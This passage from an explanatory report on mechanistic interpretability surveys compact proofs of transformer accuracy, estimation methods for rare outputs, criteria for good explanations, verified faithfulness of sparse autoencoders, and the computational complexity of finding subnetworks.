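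All the models use a similar method. A number's attention score rises steadily with its size and hardly depends on anything else, so raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the sequence 5, 8, 9, 3, the weights are roughly 0.01, 0.22, 0.77 and 0.00. The model then copies the numbers to its output in these proportions, so 9 gets the highest output score.

Each proof combines a general theorem with a calculation. The theorem states that a certain calculation on a model's weights never gives more than the model's true accuracy. Running the calculation on one model then gives a guaranteed minimum for that model. The record of the calculation is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. They compared 102 strategies, including these:

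| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (mean) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Bound parts of the model separately | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| The same, without the averaging step described below | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |

The proof with 2²⁵ operations uses the fact that attention takes an average. In the sequence 40, 12, 25, 7, the numbers 12 and 25 can both pull the output away from 40, but a mixture of the two can't do more harm than the worse one alone. If the model is right on every sequence that combines 40, a final 7 and at most one of the other two numbers, such as 40, 12, 12, 7, it must also be right on the original. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequences are. For models that find the largest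 of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

Gross and colleagues get below cubic time by bounding parts of the model separately and assuming the worst for each, but the resulting bound can be far too low. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 1. The total is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −1, so the bound is −1. If we know that the second part depends mostly on y, we can add its average for each y to the first part and separately bound only what remains. They had to study the model to know where to use this averaging step, which raised the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with almost no extra computation.

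### What the exhaustive proof leaves unexplained

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers we would still have to look up to know what the model does, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. The exhaustive proof assumes no structure, so it treats the model as a table of 2³⁰ numbers, with 64⁴ rows, one for each sequence, and 64 output scores in each row. The cubic proof replaces this with three tables of 64 by 64 numbers and two smaller ones. These tables describe how strongly each input number attracts attention, what the model outputs when it attends to an input number, and how the last input number and the positions affect the result.

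The exhaustive proof is tight because it measures the accuracy directly. It would work just as well for a model that had memorised the answers, so it doesn't tell us how the model finds the largest number. The table is an exact translation, but no one could learn the algorithm by reading its billion entries.

Gross and colleagues found that proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. They also tended to guarantee lower accuracy, because shortening a proof usually means discarding detail that matters. A fairer test of whether understanding helps is to compare proofs of the same type. Several proof strategies replace the table of attention scores with a single list of sizes, one for each number. These strategies guaranteed higher accuracy for models whose real tables were closer to this simple form.

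This is good evidence that the strength of a guarantee can measure how faithful a simplification is, but weaker evidence that proofs produce understanding. Gross and colleagues worked out the algorithm with ordinary interpretability methods before they wrote the proofs, and they acknowledge that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights. They also left the difference between real numbers and computer arithmetic to later work.

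### Why small errors make the bounds useless

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Replacing this product with a simple approximation causes little error. Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix separately, which would save the computation needed to multiply them. Each error was small, but they didn't know how the errors interact, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

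The gap between the usual error and the worst case can grow quickly as errors add up. If 1,000 errors each have a size of 0.01 and random signs, their sum is usually around 0.3, but in the worst case, when all the signs match, it is 10. To rule out the worst case, we need a reason why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no reason short enough for a person to understand.

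Later work used the same approach on other networks, including some that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, as when we carry out one permutation after another. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reports that two teams had published contradictory explanations of the same model. Wu and colleagues then showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length, so proofs can help us choose between rival explanations.

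A person still had to write the proof strategy for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate proofs automatically for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model that writes simple stories. It has about 4,000 times as many weights as the models of Gross and colleagues. The method uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in many layers with a single list of features. To bound the error at each layer, the method multiplies the previous layer's bound by the most that the layer can amplify an error, then adds a new error. If every layer can triple an error, an error in the first layer may be 81 times as large four layers later.

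The bounds are informative only within a single feed-forward layer and are too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model. Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. A change to the crosscoder's training reduced this overlap, raising the strongest feature's share of the total effect on a neuron from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. The change makes each neuron easier to describe, but it hasn't led to a useful guarantee for the model.

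### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, has since developed such estimates. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a ReLU network's average output without running the network on any input.

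Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of max(0, z) is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which we can calculate without sampling. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its pre-activation is again roughly normal. The algorithm passes the means and covariances from layer to layer, along with higher cumulants, which describe how far the distribution departs from normal.

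On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, these estimates were more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. The advantage was larger for rare outputs, whose frequency is hard to estimate by sampling. If an output occurs once in a billion inputs, a million samples will probably contain no example of it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that the Alignment Research Center would like to use such methods to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

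The experiment used untrained networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The theorems bound the average error over random networks with polynomial activation functions, so they don't guarantee that an estimate is accurate for any particular network. Like a verifier, the method also needs exact definitions of the inputs and of a bad output, which exist for board games but not for conversations.

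This approach also doesn't require anyone to understand the network. *Competing with sampling*, a post from the same organisation, says that an explanation only has to help an algorithm make better estimates, and may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The group conjectures that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. *Low probability estimation* presents this conjecture as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, though an explanation could meet that definition and still be useless to a human reader.

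### What an explanation needs besides correct outputs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take criteria for judging explanations from the philosophy of science. They say a mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real parts of it, describe how one step causes the next, and make predictions that could turn out false. Among explanations that meet these requirements, they most value those that are simple, hard to vary and fruitful.

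Different measures of simplicity can give conflicting results. We can count the things an explanation mentions, or measure the length of its text or of the shortest program that generates it. Applying the function t from the discussion of linear pieces ten times, each time to the previous output, gives a function with 1,024 pieces. A list of those pieces is long, but the description "apply t ten times" is very short.

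An explanation is hard to vary if we can't easily adjust it to fit observations that contradict it. A table of all inputs and outputs is easy to vary, because we can fit any surprising output by changing one row. The account of how models find the largest number is much harder to vary. If a model attended more to 12 than to 40, we couldn't repair the account without giving up its main claim.

A fruitful explanation predicts things that its authors didn't use to construct it, or helps with a practical task. In research on neural networks, the most important predictions concern interventions, such as switching off a neuron. Matching every output isn't enough for this. Take the two networks from the discussion of Łukasiewicz logic that both compute min(x, y):

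y − max(0, y − x) and x − max(0, x − y).

At x = 0.2 and y = 0.7, both networks output 0.2. If we switch off the ReLU, the first network outputs 0.7 and the second still outputs 0.2. The formula min(x, y) is an exact translation of both networks, but we can't use it to predict either result. An equivalent decision tree has the same limitation if it describes only the function.

To predict the effects of interventions, an explanation must specify which of its parts correspond to which parts of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a standard test of this correspondence. Researchers change a variable in the proposed algorithm, make the corresponding change to the network's activations, and compare the outputs. The algorithm "find how far y exceeds x, then subtract that from y" passes for the first network and fails for the second. The test assumes that different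 variables correspond to separate activations, which may not be true in real networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs promising because such proofs take many of these qualities into account. A proof has to be accurate, and its length measures one kind of simplicity. But a short proof can still use quantities that mean nothing to a reader.

### Is simplification the problem?

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) come close to the view that faithfulness means computing the same thing as the model, and that explanations go wrong when researchers simplify. They argue that when researchers interpret a language model by studying a simpler network that imitates part of it, as they often do with sparse autoencoders, we can trust what we learn from the imitation only as far as its computation matches the model's.

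They tested imitations for five families of models, from GPT-2 to the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, by replacing words with synonyms. Replacing a single word often changed the features that an auditor would read. In the most sensitive layer of GPT-2, only about 8 or 9 of the autoencoder's 20 strongest features stayed the same. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activated features about dangerous cultures, but after a small change of wording, the strongest features were about workplace culture.

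Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the largest difference between a layer and its imitation over a continuous set of activations. In GPT-2, the difference grew in later layers, and attacks confirmed that loose bounds weren't the only cause. Retraining one autoencoder using the verifier's bounds reduced the guaranteed maximum difference by about 90%. It also left fewer features active, so the explanation became both simpler and more faithful.

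But even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would survive a change of wording. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed after 21% of the single-synonym replacements. The proofs also treat each layer separately. They use a set of activations built from examples at that layer, because verifiers can't yet track all the possible changes from the input through the whole model.

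These results are a good reason to check simplified explanations, but they don't show that matching the network exactly is enough to make an explanation good. If it were, a copy of the network would be the best explanation of it. Comparing every layer, as Ladner and Althoff do, is more informative than comparing only final outputs, because it also covers changes to the activations inside the chosen set. Even so, we need another reason to prefer one exact description to another.

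### The cost of finding the shortest reason

If we want a short explanation that is also exact, a computer has to find it. One kind of explanation lists input values that guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are, like the three white pixels that guaranteed the answer "0" in Shi and colleagues' digit network. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to answer such questions for three kinds of model with true/false inputs:

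| Question | Decision diagram | Single threshold neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these input values guarantee the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer input values guarantee it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases give "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

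The diagrams, which include decision trees, test no input more than once on any path. Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems thought to be harder than NP. For a ReLU network, even if we guess the right set of inputs, checking the guess is still a coNP-complete problem.

Barceló and colleagues take these results as support for the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but they don't claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability. The times in the table are relative to the size of the given model, and a diagram can be exponentially larger than an equivalent network.

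The length of an explanation can also depend on which inputs it must cover. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks with four possible values each. Eleven blocks were enough to determine every answer on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary across all 4.3 billion possible combinations of values. Simas could check all the combinations because the classifier was a decision tree. For a compact circuit, even checking whether a single input variable is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

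### Finding the part of a network that does the work

Interpretability researchers also look for a small part of a network that produces a certain behaviour on its own. They call it a circuit, but this report uses "subnetwork" to avoid confusion with Boolean circuits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that deciding whether any subnetwork of a given size reproduces the network's output is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs. The problem stays hard for shallow networks, and finding a subnetwork close to the smallest size is also hard.

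A less demanding search takes only polynomial time. It puts the neurons in a list and keeps only the first k, setting the outputs of the others to zero. If the full list gives the right answer and the empty list doesn't, at some point removing one more neuron turns a right answer into a wrong one. Binary search finds such a point with about 20 tests for a million neurons. We then have a subnetwork that gives the right answer but fails without its last neuron, though many of its other neurons may be unnecessary.

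Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods mostly find subnetworks of this kind. This would explain why the results often contain superfluous neurons and stop matching the model outside the test data. Their theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far are evidence against this.

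Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove guarantees over continuous sets of inputs. They give the same input to the full network and a candidate subnetwork, and the verifier tries to prove that the output scores never differ by more than a set tolerance. Their algorithm goes through the components one by one and removes each one it can without losing the guarantee. They compared it with the usual approach, which checks the difference only on sample inputs. In the table, "reliable" means the subnetwork stays within the tolerance everywhere in a small region around the samples.

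| Task | Samples: mean size | Reliable | Mean time | Verifier: mean size | Reliable | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 neurons | 100% | 612 s |
| Colour photographs | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 filters | 100% | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 filters | 100% | 991 s |

The 100% follows from the method, which accepts only removals that the verifier can prove safe. The more interesting result is that the guarantee required keeping at most about three extra components on average. Although the networks are small image classifiers of the kind used in the verification competition, a search could take most of an hour.

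Setting the removed components to zero can put the subnetwork in a state that never occurs in the full network. Hadad and colleagues therefore also let the removed components take any values they would have for inputs in a certain region. Under some further conditions, a working subnetwork then keeps working when components are added to it. This guarantees that the one-by-one search ends with a subnetwork that would stop working if any component, or any group of components, were removed.

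Such a subnetwork needn't be the smallest or the only one. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six components whose outputs the network combines with exclusive or, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The network always outputs its input x₂. One component outputs x₂ directly, so it is enough by itself. Two others output x₁ and "x₁ exclusive-or x₂", which also combine to x₂. Both subnetworks match the full network on every input, neither contains an unnecessary component, and they have no components in common.
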